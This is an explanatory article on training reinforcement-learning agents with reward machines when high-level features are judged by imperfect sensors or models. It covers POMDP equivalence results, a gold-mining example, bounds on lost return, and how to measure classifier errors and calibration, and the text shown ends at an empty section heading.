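# Training agents on imperfect judgements of high-level features

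## The problem: tasks defined by features the agent cannot observe exactly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect more reward, a number the environment returns after each action. Designers often want to tie the reward to a high-level fact, such as whether the traffic light is red, the robot is holding the cup, or the ore in the bucket is gold. But the agent receives only camera images or laser readings, and the sensor, trained classifier or large pretrained model that judges the fact from these is sometimes wrong. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that loses reward for driving through a red light, but slush on the lens, glare from the sun or a truck in front may hide the light from its camera.

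How much damage such errors do depends on where and when they enter. They may affect only what the agent observes, or also the rewards it learns from. They may be present from the start of training or appear only after the agent is deployed.

### Acting on partial observations

The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action it could take next. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, so the sum takes the form r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

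In the simplest formal setting, the Markov decision process, the agent sees the full state of the world at every step. "Markov" means that the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier events. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state. A POMDP consists of sets of states, observations and actions, a reward function, and the probabilities that govern how an episode starts, how each action changes the state and which observation each state produces.

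Memory helps because two different states can produce the same observation. The agent's history at time t is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode, h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). A driver who saw the light turn yellow a second ago knows more about its current colour than one who has just come up behind the truck, although both now see the same tailgate.

### Propositions, labels and reward machines

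A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about a high-level feature or event, such as "the light is red". At each step, the labelling function takes the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returns exactly the propositions that are true for that transition. The agent usually cannot consult this function.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what labels do using a small office on a 12-by-9 grid. A robot must visit the coffee machine and then the office, and earns a reward of 1 on completing the task. Suppose it starts one cell to the right of the machine and moves left, right, down and down again. The labelling function returns nothing for the starting position, then coffee, nothing, nothing and office for the four moves, and the robot earns 1. A second robot that starts in the same cell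 and moves down twice reaches the same office by the same final move, but earns 0. No rule that looks only at the current position and action can give both robots the correct reward, because the reward also depends on whether the robot visited the coffee machine earlier.

A reward machine repairs this. It is a finite-state machine that reads propositions, tracks progress through a task and gives out rewards. Its current state is the task state, which records how far the task has really progressed; in the office there is one task state for "no coffee yet" and another for "coffee collected". If the world moves from s to s′ under action a, and L stands for the labelling function, then

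next task state = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and reward = ρ(u, L(s, a, s′)),

where u is the old task state and δ and ρ are two fixed lookup tables that make up the machine.

Both robots stand in the office, but the first arrived there in the task state "coffee collected" and the second in "no coffee yet", so the machine rewards them differently. The reward now depends only on the present, as long as the present includes the pair (s, u). The pair is also Markov, because the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) equals the probability of moving from s to s′ if the machine moves from u to u′ on the labels of that transition, and is zero otherwise. Standard learning algorithms therefore work on the enlarged state. The machine also shows the learner the stages of the task, which can greatly reduce the experience it needs.

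*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the reward machine as a storage medium and the labelling function as the source of the information in it. In the paper's example, an agent can see only the room it is in, but it can learn from the machine's state that there is a cookie in another room, because the labelling function supplied that fact. An exact labelling function may even supply facts that the agent's own observations could never have contained, so a designer who assumes one may be giving the agent better information than it will have once deployed.

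### The Gold Mining problem

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem in which a mining robot moves around a four-by-four grid. The robot can move in the four compass directions or dig, and it always observes its own position. Its task is to dig up at least one chunk of gold and take it to the depot in the bottom-left corner. The two propositions are "gold", which is true when the robot digs in any cell of the right-hand column, and "depot", which is true when the robot is in the corner cell.

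Two cells in the second column contain iron pyrite, or fool's gold, which is worthless. The robot cannot reliably tell pyrite from gold, so it has only a probability that each cell contains gold. Li and colleagues' poster for the paper shows all sixteen probabilities: 0.8 for each of the four cells with real gold, 0.6 for one pyrite cell, 0.3 for the other, and 0 for the remaining ten. These numbers depend only on the robot's position, not on its earlier history. Whether a cell contains gold is also fixed, so it yields gold at every dig or at none.

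The reward machine has two working stages and an end state:

| Task state | Propositions that are true | Next task state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold yet | Gold, and not depot | Has gold | 0 |
| No gold yet | Depot | End | 0 |
| Has gold | Depot | End | 1 |
| No gold yet, or has gold | Any other combination | Unchanged | 0 |

In their experiments, Li and colleagues also subtract 0.02 from the reward for each move, to favour short routes. Before discounting, a robot that makes ten moves earns a total reward of 0.8 if it delivers gold and −0.2 if it delivers pyrite.

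With exact labels the task would be easy. Sixteen positions and two working task states make 32 situations, and a good policy digs for gold in the first task state and heads for the depot in the second. Without exact labels, the robot does not know which task state it is in. A successful dig earns no reward, so the robot gets no hint from the reward until it reaches the depot, and by then the episode is over. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to a POMDP in which the robot sees its position perfectly but cannot see the task state.

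A robot that takes the likelier answer as true will dig once in the cell where the probability of gold is 0.6, count the gold as found, and walk to the depot without any. A more careful robot digs in several cells before it leaves, so it must remember which cells it has already tried. Li and colleagues therefore gave every robot that lacked exact labels six yes-or-no memory entries, one for each cell where the probability of gold is above zero.

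### Abstraction models and what they return

The sixteen probabilities are a very small abstraction model. An abstraction model is any sensor, classifier or pretrained model that estimates high-level features from what the agent has observed and done, whereas the labelling function needs the true state of the world. Li and colleagues write an abstraction model as a map M: H → Z from the set H of possible histories to a set Z of features. Its output can be of any kind that helps the agent, and it does not have to be correct, which is the main reason such models are so much easier to obtain.

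Three kinds of output are common. The table shows what each would be in Gold Mining just after the robot's first dig of the episode, if it digs in the pyrite cell with probability 0.6.

| Output | Formal type | Value after the dig |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | A set of propositions | Gold |
| Probability over labels | A distribution over sets of propositions | Gold 0.6, nothing 0.4 |
| Belief over task states | A distribution over the reward machine's states | Has gold 0.6, no gold yet 0.4 |

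The hard label comes from a threshold of 50%, and it is wrong here. The same threshold gives the right answer in fifteen of the grid's sixteen cells, but the one error is in a cell where a robot looking for gold has good reason to dig. A hard label also does not distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.99.

Some devices return only hard labels, so the designer must supply the probabilities. Parac and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their coffee sensor fires 99% of the time when there is coffee and does not fire 99% of the time when there is none. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so before the sensor fires the probability of coffee is about 0.019. After it fires, the probability is 0.99 × 0.019 divided by the total probability that the sensor fires, correctly or not, or about 0.65. Even with a 1% error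 rate, the robot is then about as uncertain about the coffee as the miner is about its worst cell.

A belief over task states, the third output in the table, is the agent's probability distribution over how far the task has progressed. It is the most useful output for the policy, because future rewards depend on past labels only through the task state. Its drawback is that a model trained to predict the state of one reward machine needs new training data when the machine changes, whereas a model that recognises gold and depots can be reused for any task that uses those two propositions. To track the task state, Li and colleagues use naive tracking for hard labels, independent belief updating for probabilities over labels, and temporal dependency modelling for direct predictions of the state.

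### What the agent has in training and at deployment

In the basic setting of Li and colleagues, the agent receives true rewards only during training. The labelling function, perhaps inside a simulator or in a supervisor's judgement, determines the reward machine's rewards, but the agent never sees the labels. At deployment, the policy uses only the agent's history and the abstraction model. Two variants of this setting change who has access to what.

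| What the agent can use | Basic setting | Exact labels in training only | Rewards from the model too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own history | Training and deployment | Training and deployment | Training and deployment |
| The reward machine | Training and deployment | Training and deployment | Training and deployment |
| The abstraction model | Training and deployment | Deployment; optional in training | Training and deployment |
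| True labels | Never | Training only | Never, apart from data used to build the model |
| True rewards | Training only | Training only | Never |

It is often reasonable to assume that the agent receives true rewards in training. For example, someone can assay the ore at the depot even if the robot cannot do so in the mine. Parac and colleagues similarly assume that the agent always learns for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. They have in mind a supervisor, such as a human, who can judge the finished task. The assumption is valuable because it confines errors to the policy's inputs. A delivery of pyrite earns no reward for delivery, whatever the model's output, so the agent is still trained on the real task.

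"Never" in the row for true labels means that the policy had no direct access to them. Li and colleagues did use true labels to train the abstraction models for their three larger environments. They trained the models on 2,000 episodes each, between 103,000 and 3.7 million interactions, with labels and task states from the true labelling function. In two of the three environments, they also fine-tuned the models on the policy's own data during training. In Gold Mining, the probabilities are given. A designer without such data has to find a ready-made model.

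An agent can also start without a working model and learn one from the true rewards. *DeepDFA* (2026) does this for an agent that knows its task as a state machine but does not know what the symbols look like. A randomly initialised network predicts the symbols, and the state machine converts them into predicted rewards. At regular intervals, the network trains on the gap between these and the rewards the agent received. The tracked task state is unreliable at first and improves as the network's predictions do. The method needs true rewards during training because they are the only evidence of what the symbols mean.

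The variant with exact labels in training arises when the agent learns in a simulator, where the true state is known, or with better sensors than it will have later. Theorists call this extra information privileged. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) states the general form: the learner may use the underlying state during training, but the goal is a policy that acts on histories alone, since the agent will have nothing else at deployment. A designer can also ignore this difference. Nodari and Cerutti (2023) tested that case in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with perfect labels and hand-made reward machines until performance was optimal, and only then introduced errors, altering one randomly picked item in the labelling function's output with a chosen probability at each step.

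When the model also supplies the rewards, there is no outside check on its errors. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), for example, learns the meanings of individual symbols from a small dataset of trajectories, then composes rewards from them for any task that a reward machine can express. This is a large gain, since nobody has to judge the agent's attempts at a new task, but it is also a risk. In the mine, if the model sets rewards using a 50% threshold, the robot receives a reward of 1 every time it visits the 0.6 cell and returns to the depot. If the model is wrong about that cell, nothing in the robot's experience will reveal the mistake.

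### How the question arose

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 and made a labelling function part of the problem definition. Robot motion planning research had already considered uncertain labels. In 2011, Ding, Smith and colleagues used propositions that hold in a given state only with some probability. But as Li and colleagues point out, solutions from that field nearly always need a state space small enough to list in a table, which rules out camera images. Research on learning agents mostly kept assuming exact labels. In its survey of related work, *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) cites six papers that assume perfectly observable propositions and three that allow some noise.

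Later work has questioned this assumption further. Parac and colleagues began learning reward machines from uncertain labels in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), and in 2026 they still find that most methods for learning such machines assume a perfect detector of events. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues call a known mapping from observations to symbols unrealistic, and train the mapping together with the policy. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a notation for statements about order in time, such as "eventually gold, and after that eventually the depot". Programs can translate its formulas into state machines much like a reward machine.

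Most work still assumes exact labels. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) train simulated robot arms, drones and a four-legged robot to follow such formulas. They say that they "assume access to a ground-truth labeling function", as most others in their field do. They add that in real applications the labels would have to be estimated through perception and would therefore be uncertain, and they leave that case to future work. Their method also uses rough measures of how close the robot is to each subgoal, but they are much less concerned about errors in these, because a poor measure can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. Errors in the labelling function, however, can change what counts as completing the task.

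## When an imperfect model costs nothing and when it costs return

As long as the agent trains on true rewards, errors in the abstraction model affect the policy only through its inputs. Li and colleagues prove three theorems about the best possible policy in this situation. Under their assumptions, the model's quality makes no difference to that policy. Real agents rarely meet those assumptions, so in practice the model's quality often does matter. How much return is lost then depends mainly on whether an error changes what the agent does.

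### The best policy does not depend on the model

Theorem 4.1 generalises the Gold Mining result from the last section. For any environment, reward machine, hidden labelling function and abstraction model, the resulting task is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, u) from that section. The proof constructs this POMDP directly. The pair changes and produces rewards just as it does with exact labels, but the agent's observations depend only on s, so the agent cannot see the task state u.

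"Equivalent" has an exact meaning here. Every policy for one problem has a partner for the other, and the two partners behave identically after the same history and earn the same expected return. In the original task a policy may use both the history and the model's outputs so far, whereas a policy for the POMDP has only the history. This is no handicap, because the model computes its outputs from the history. If zₜ = M(hₜ) is the output at time t, then the policy π(a | hₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) has the partner

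π′(a | hₜ) = π(a | hₜ, M(h₁), …, M(hₜ)),

which simply runs the model inside the policy. The current history contains all the earlier ones, so nothing is missing.

The abstraction model is not part of the POMDP. It follows almost immediately that replacing a model M with another model M′ gives an equivalent problem (Theorem 4.2). A policy designed for M can ignore the outputs of M′ and compute M's outputs itself. The highest achievable return is therefore the same with an excellent classifier, a poor one, or one that outputs "no gold" at every step.

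A pretrained model contains knowledge of how observations relate to features, such as what gold looks like. The best policy for an environment already takes this relation into account, so the model adds no information about the current episode. A good model does help a learner that has not yet found the best policy.

### When hiding the labels costs return

Theorem 4.3 compares the agent with one that also sees the true labels after each action. If the agent observes the full state, the labels do not increase the best policy's return, because the history already determines them. They may add information when the agent observes only part of the world, as in the example of the cookie in the other room.

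Gold Mining counts as fully observed because the robot sees its position and the same four cells contain gold in every episode. The best policy digs once in one of those cells and then walks to the depot, as it would with exact labels. The probability of 0.6 for the pyrite cell describes what the robot knows before it learns from rewards, although the cell's contents are not random. If the ore moved before each episode, the layout would be part of the hidden state, and a label after each dig would be valuable because the robot could leave as soon as it found gold.

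To show that the loss can be large, Li and colleagues use a world with only two states, s⁰ and s¹. Each is equally likely at the start, and the world then stays in the same state for the whole episode. The agent always receives the same observation, so it learns nothing about which state it is in. It has two actions, a⁰ and a¹, and earns 1 for the action that matches the state and 0 for the other. The single proposition is true when the state is s⁰. (Strictly, a reward machine would need a second proposition to record the action, but the agent knows its own action, so this changes nothing.)

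Without labels, the agent can only guess, and it earns 0.5 per step on average. With labels, it has to guess only on the first step, because the label for that step then identifies the state. The agent earns 1 at every later step. Over ten steps, the expected total is 5 without labels and 9.5 with them.

No abstraction model could reduce this loss, because the observations contain nothing on which to base a judgement. The example also depends on keeping rewards out of the policy's inputs. Seeing the reward after the first guess would also reveal the state to the agent, but true rewards are unavailable at deployment.

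### What the theorems leave out

The proof of Theorem 4.2 assumes that the policy receives the whole history. Designers often give the policy much less. Suppose a car's camera shows the traffic light clearly, but the policy receives only a classifier's current output, "red" or "not red", which is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the light is red. If the two cases are equally common, and the right response earns 1 and the wrong one 0, this policy can earn at most 0.9 on average. A policy that received the image could learn to identify the light directly. A better classifier raises the highest return that the restricted policy can achieve.

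A short memory has a similar effect. Without the six memory entries, the mining robot's policy would depend only on the robot's position and its belief that it has gold. The robot could be in a cell where it puts the probability of gold at 0.8, with its belief that it has gold also at 0.8. It may have just dug there, in which case digging again is pointless. Or it may have dug in another 0.8 cell and walked over, in which case one more dig would raise its belief to 0.96, if it treats the cells as independent. The policy has to treat both cases alike because its inputs are the same.

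Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, note that policies based on the last few observations, or on a small finite memory, have no guarantee of how close they are to optimal. Recurrent neural networks, which learn what to remember, also lack this guarantee, although they do well on many benchmarks.

Even with the full history, the best policy may be too hard to find. Solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The worst-case running time of the standard exact methods grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. Li and colleagues' experiments showed this difficulty in practice. Their "memory-only" agents, which remembered the past but did not use the reward machine, made little progress in any environment. In the three larger environments, these agents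 used a recurrent network and proximal policy optimisation, a popular learning algorithm. By Theorem 4.2, they could in principle have achieved the same best return as the agents with good models. The best agents that tracked the task state did about as well as an agent with exact labels.

Theorem 4.2 also doesn't cover separate sensors. It covers models that compute their output from the history, such as a neural network that processes the camera images. A metal detector on the robot's arm responds to the ore itself, so its reading can contain information that the history lacks. The reading therefore belongs among the observations, and replacing the detector with a better one changes the POMDP and may change its best return. The same applies to the coffee sensor of Parac and colleagues whenever the robot cannot tell from its position where the coffee is.

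Extra information can also make a problem easier to solve. Zhang and Liu, in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, add an imaginary oracle that reveals which region of the state space the agent is in. They solve this easier problem and use its solution to construct an approximate policy for the original. A more informative oracle reduces the computation needed for planning but may make the approximation worse.

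### The cost of one decision

When an agent acts on a belief instead of learning the best response to every history, an error in the belief can reduce its return. For a single decision, a short argument bounds this reduction.

Let b be the correct belief about the unknown facts, which consists of the probabilities that follow from the agent's history and how the environment really works. Let b̂ be the belief the agent uses. The total variation distance e between them is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. For a single yes-or-no fact, e is the difference between the two probabilities that it is true. Suppose every payoff lies between 0 and R, and write V(a; b) for the expected payoff of action a under belief b.

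Switching from one belief to the other moves a total probability of e between outcomes. This can change the average of numbers between 0 and R by at most eR, so V(a; b) and V(a; b̂) differ by at most eR for every action. Now let a* be the best action under the correct belief and â the best under the belief used. Then

V(a*; b) ≤ V(a*; b̂) + eR ≤ V(â; b̂) + eR ≤ V(â; b) + 2eR.

The middle step holds because the agent chose â as the best action under b̂. The loss is therefore at most 2eR. If both beliefs lead to the same action, the loss is zero, however large e is.

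In the two-state world, suppose that some evidence makes the correct probability of s⁰ equal to 0.7. An agent that uses 0.99 still picks a⁰, so its error of 0.29 doesn't reduce its expected return. An agent that uses 0.49 picks a¹ and gets an expected return of 0.3 instead of 0.7. Its error is only 0.21, but its loss of 0.4 is close to the limit of 0.42. No smaller limit holds in general, because the loss gets arbitrarily close to 2eR as the agent's belief approaches 0.5 from the wrong side.

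In this argument, e measures the error after one particular history. A well-calibrated model can still have a large e, because calibration concerns averages over many cases.

### How many sites to search

A robot has to deliver a part. It can search any number of distinct sites, each of which holds a part with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Each search costs 0.1. Delivery pays 1 if the robot has a part, and the robot gets no feedback before then. Because it learns nothing along the way, it is really making one decision, the number of searches n. Its expected return is

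1 − 0.7ⁿ − 0.1n.

The nth search helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so it raises the expected payoff by 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹. This gain is 0.103 for the fourth search, just more than the cost, and 0.072 for the fifth, so the robot should search four sites. A robot that plans with some other probability p uses p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ instead. The last column of the table shows which values of p lead to each number of searches.

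| Searches | True chance of having a part | True expected return | Values of p that lead to this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.11, or above 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.13, or 0.59 to 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.357 | 0.13 to 0.18, or 0.32 to 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.360 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | None |

A robot that plans with a 0.25 chance of success per search makes four searches, and its error doesn't reduce its return. A robot that plans with 0.9 calculates that a second search would add only 0.09, so it stops after one. Its predicted return is 0.80, but its actual return is 0.20, while four searches would have returned 0.36.

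The size of the error in the probability is a poor guide to how much return the robot loses. If the robot plans with a probability of 0.5, which is 0.20 too high, it loses about 0.003. If it plans with 0.09, which is 0.21 too low, it never searches and loses the whole 0.36.

The limit of 2eR holds here, but it is loose. The relevant unknown is which site is the first to hold a part, and for any fixed number of searches the return varies by at most 1, so R = 1. Planning with 0.25 instead of 0.3 gives an e of about 0.08, so the limit allows a loss of 0.16, though the actual loss is zero. Planning with 0.9 gives an e of 0.6, so the limit allows a loss of 1.2, which is more than the robot's highest possible return.

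A worse model leads to a lower return in this example, which is still consistent with Theorem 4.2 because the robot plans with the model's number and never checks the plan against experience. If it tried each number of searches often enough and compared the true rewards, it would settle on four whatever the model's output. About 60 trials of each plan are enough to separate four searches from one, the larger mistake, by two standard errors. Separating four from three takes about 190,000 trials of each, but choosing three instead of four loses only 0.003.

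### Errors over many steps

In a longer task, each action also affects what the agent will know and face later. Subramanian and colleagues analyse this case through the summary that the agent keeps of its history, which might include the robot's position, its belief about the task state and some memory entries. They call the summary an information state if it is as good as the full history for predicting the expected reward and the summary's own next value after any action. An agent that plans with an information state can achieve the same expected return as one that plans with the full history.

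The correct belief over the hidden states of a POMDP is an information state, but a much simpler summary is sometimes enough. In one example, a machine's wear is visible only when somebody inspects it, and the operator needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. An information state can also leave out any feature that affects neither the rewards nor the rest of the summary, so a model can be wrong about such features without reducing the return.

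An approximate information state has to make the same two predictions only roughly. Suppose that after every history and every action, the predicted reward is within ε of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of the next summary is within total variation distance δ of the true one. The agent finds the best plan for its predictions and carries it out in the real environment. Subramanian and colleagues prove that it then loses at most 2α, where for a task of T steps

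α = Tε + δ(w₂ + w₃ + … + w_T),

and w_t is the gap between the highest and lowest returns that the agent could predict from step t onwards. (They define total variation as twice the usual quantity. The formulas here use the usual one.)

The proof works backwards from the last step. Each earlier step adds an error of ε in the reward and an error of at most δw from a wrong prediction of the next summary. The factor of 2 again appears because the agent may overrate its own plan and underrate the best one. With a single step, α is ε. A belief at distance e from the correct one predicts rewards to within eR, so the result is again 2eR.

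The limit becomes weak quickly. Consider a task that pays at most 1 in total, with perfect reward predictions and δ = 0.01. After 50 steps the limit on the loss is 2 × 49 × 0.01 = 0.98, almost everything the agent could earn. For a task that goes on for ever, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ below 1, the limit is

2ε/(1 − γ) + 2γδ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. Even if ε is zero, the limit is below 100 only when δ is below about 0.005. These worst cases assume that errors occur after every history and always push the agent in the wrong direction. An agent whose errors never change its actions loses no return.

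Subramanian and colleagues also apply the result to approximate beliefs. They find that the loss is at most 2εr/(1 − γ) + 6γεr/(1 − γ)² if the absolute differences between the approximate and correct probabilities add up to at most ε after every history, and no reward is larger than r in absolute value. For γ = 0.99 and r = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.002. The condition applies to the belief over all hidden states, which in tasks with reward machines covers the state of the world as well as the task state, so an accurate belief about the task state alone does not satisfy it.

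Researchers still use the two conditions. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) applies them to an agent that sorts its histories into groups and treats each group as a state, and *AURA* (2026) applies them to the compressed memory of robot policies.

An older line of work deals with agents that see the full state but treat some states as the same. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1. They merge similar states, give each merged state a weighted average of the original rewards and transition probabilities, and find the best policy for this smaller problem. They then ask how much return that policy loses in the original problem.

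How much return an agent loses by merging similar states depends on what "similar" means. One option is to merge two states only if every action has nearly the same value in both. An action's value is the expected return from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. If these values differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This fits the idea that a model can safely confuse situations that call for the same response. In Gold Mining, merging "has gold" with "no gold yet" one step from the depot is not safe. Ignoring the penalty for moving, stepping into the depot is worth 1 with gold and 0 without it, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

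A designer can also merge states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. Checking this doesn't require solving the task first, but the guarantee is much weaker. With N states, the loss is at most 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³. Abel and colleagues note that such bounds are uninformative once they exceed the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and the 32 combinations of position and working task state in Gold Mining, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 1.6 millionths. Subramanian and colleagues give a bound that is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this example.

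Both guarantees assume that the current state alone determines which states the agent confuses. A classifier that can give different answers for the same state violates this assumption, so the designer has to use the conditions for approximate information states, which apply to any summary of the history.

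## Choosing an abstraction model and measuring its errors

In principle, the best policy does not depend on which abstraction model is used, but policies with short memories and limited training usually do better with a good abstraction model. A designer can use a physical sensor, train a classifier for the task, or write questions for a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and text and returns text.

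### The candidates

| | Physical sensor | Classifier trained for the task | Pretrained vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Enough to measure its error rates | A large set from the same environment | None to run it, some to measure its error rates |
| Reuse | Any task with the same feature | Any task with the same propositions and similar scenes | Any feature that a question can describe |
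| Cost per judgement | Close to zero | Low | High |
| Typical errors | False alarms, misses and lasting faults | Rare events, unfamiliar scenes | Physical contact, spatial relations, hidden objects |

A classifier needs the most labels. Li and colleagues got them from simulators, but on a real robot somebody has to produce the labels, and the most important events may be very rare. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found in *Guardian* that the scarcity of recorded robot failures severely limits how well failure detectors generalise, so they made their own failure examples by altering recordings of successful attempts.

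With a vision-language model, adding a proposition only requires writing another question, but each answer takes far more computation. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) measured 0.257 seconds per judgement for a 27-billion-parameter model on one H100, a data-centre processor. At this rate, a million judgements made one after another would take about three days and cost about $190 in rented computing.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) found it impractical to query a vision-language model at every training step. Instead, they used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, to label recorded images once. They then trained a small network to imitate those labels, and it labelled each new image while the agent trained. For a simple grid world with five propositions, labelling about 47,000 recorded steps took roughly 234,000 judgements from Gemma.

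A small network trained to imitate Gemma's labels avoids some of Gemma's errors and repeats others. In the grid world, Gemma's labels were 99.6% accurate and the network's were 100% accurate after rounding, probably because the network learned the general pattern and not the scattered exceptions. In a simulated robot scene, Gemma was right only 59.0% of the time about whether a window was fully open, and the network trained on its labels was right 58.3% of the time. Labelling more images in the same way would not fix such consistent errors, because the network learns them as if they were correct.

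### Why accuracy misleads for rare events

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. When a feature is rare, a model that never reports it can have high accuracy, so a designer needs two separate rates. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the probability that the model reports the feature when it is present. Specificity is the probability that the model does not report the feature when it is absent. The false-negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

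Both rates are 0.99 for the coffee sensor of Parac and colleagues. Suppose the robot spends 100 steps in each of the 108 cells, so 200 of its 10,800 steps are at the two coffee machines. The table shows the expected results for this sensor, a worse one, and a broken one that never fires.

| | Both rates 0.99 | Both rates 0.90 | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 198 | 180 | 0 |
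| False alarms | 106 | 1,060 | 0 |
| Misses | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Probability of coffee after a detection | 0.65 | 0.15 | No detections |

The broken sensor is more accurate than the one with rates of 0.90. The last row shows the precision, which is the share of reports that are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same figures in a form that is easy to use by hand:

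odds after a detection = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

Before a detection, the odds of coffee are 2 to 106, or 1 to 53. A detection from the better sensor multiplies them by 99, but one from the worse sensor multiplies them by only 9. To be 95% sure of coffee after one detection, the robot would need a factor of about 1,000, so the sensor could give at most one false alarm in every 1,000 steps without coffee. The better sensor is much more reliable when it detects nothing, which lowers the probability of coffee to 0.0002.

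Precision also depends on the policy. The prior of 2/108 is based on the robot visiting all cells equally often. A trained robot might walk straight to the machine and spend one step in ten there. That would raise the prior to 1/10 and the precision to 0.92, although the sensor is the same. Sensitivity and specificity are often more stable than precision when the policy changes, so they are the better figures to record.

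Gemma's labels in Parac and Ardon's experiments show both effects. In the grid world, the agent stood on a circle in 4.3% of the images. Gemma's accuracy in detecting this was 99.4%, but its precision was 88.5%, so about one in nine of its positive labels was wrong. In the robot scene, the window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time, more often than Gemma. The published figures imply that Gemma labelled the window as open in 40% of the images where it was and 30% of those where it was not, so a "yes" from Gemma added very little information.

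### Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart

Many models return a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a model is calibrated if the feature is present in a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p. Three scores are common. In each, p is the model's probability for a case, and y is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.

- For the expected calibration error, the designer sorts the cases into bins by p, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the error is the gap between the average p and the share of cases with the feature. The score is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.
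- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². A perfect model scores 0, and one that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25.
- The log score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always returns 0.5 scores −0.69. A single case in which the correct answer had a probability of zero makes the score minus infinity.

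Calibration is different from the ability to tell cases apart. A common measure of that ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random case with the feature gets a higher score than a random case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The six uncertain cells in Gold Mining show the difference. The table compares the robot's own model with one that assigns 0.67 to each.

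| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for gold, 0.6 and 0.3 for pyrite | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.36 | 1 |
| 0.67 for every cell | 0 | 0.22 | −0.64 | 0.5 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, since four of the six cells contain gold, but it doesn't help the robot choose a cell. The first model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.7 would separate gold from pyrite without error. The Brier and log scores depend on both calibration and how well a model separates the two minerals. Here the first model is better on both scores, so a designer who chose by calibration error alone would pick the wrong model.

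### Who needs calibrated probabilities

A policy trained with the model in the loop often doesn't need the model to be calibrated. Suppose the model returns p² when the correct probability is p, so it returns 0.81 instead of 0.9. During training, the policy can learn from the true rewards which action works best when the input is 0.81, without anyone working out that 0.81 stands for 0.9.

This works only if the distortion is invertible and stable. If the model returned 0.99 for every probability above 0.5, the policy could not distinguish a case at 0.6 from one at 0.95 unless its other inputs separated them. If 0.81 stood for 0.9 by day and 0.6 by night, and the policy's inputs did not distinguish day from night, it could learn only a compromise. The distortion also has to stay the same after training. Calibration may change at deployment, and even switching to a better-calibrated model may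 require retraining the policy.

Formulas for updating beliefs and fixed safety rules, such as "enter the junction only if the probability of a red light is below 0.01", use the model's number without correcting it for error. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a planner that uses probabilities this way. It takes a probability for each feature from a vision-language model and computes a belief over combinations of features. It then selects combinations whose total probability reaches a threshold and searches for a plan that works in all of them.

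Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the model gives each of four independent features a probability of 0.99. The most likely combination has a probability of 0.96, so the planner can ignore all the others. But if the model is right about each feature only 90% of the time, the true probability of that combination is 0.66, and the planner prepares for the wrong situation in about a third of cases.

### Recalibrating a model

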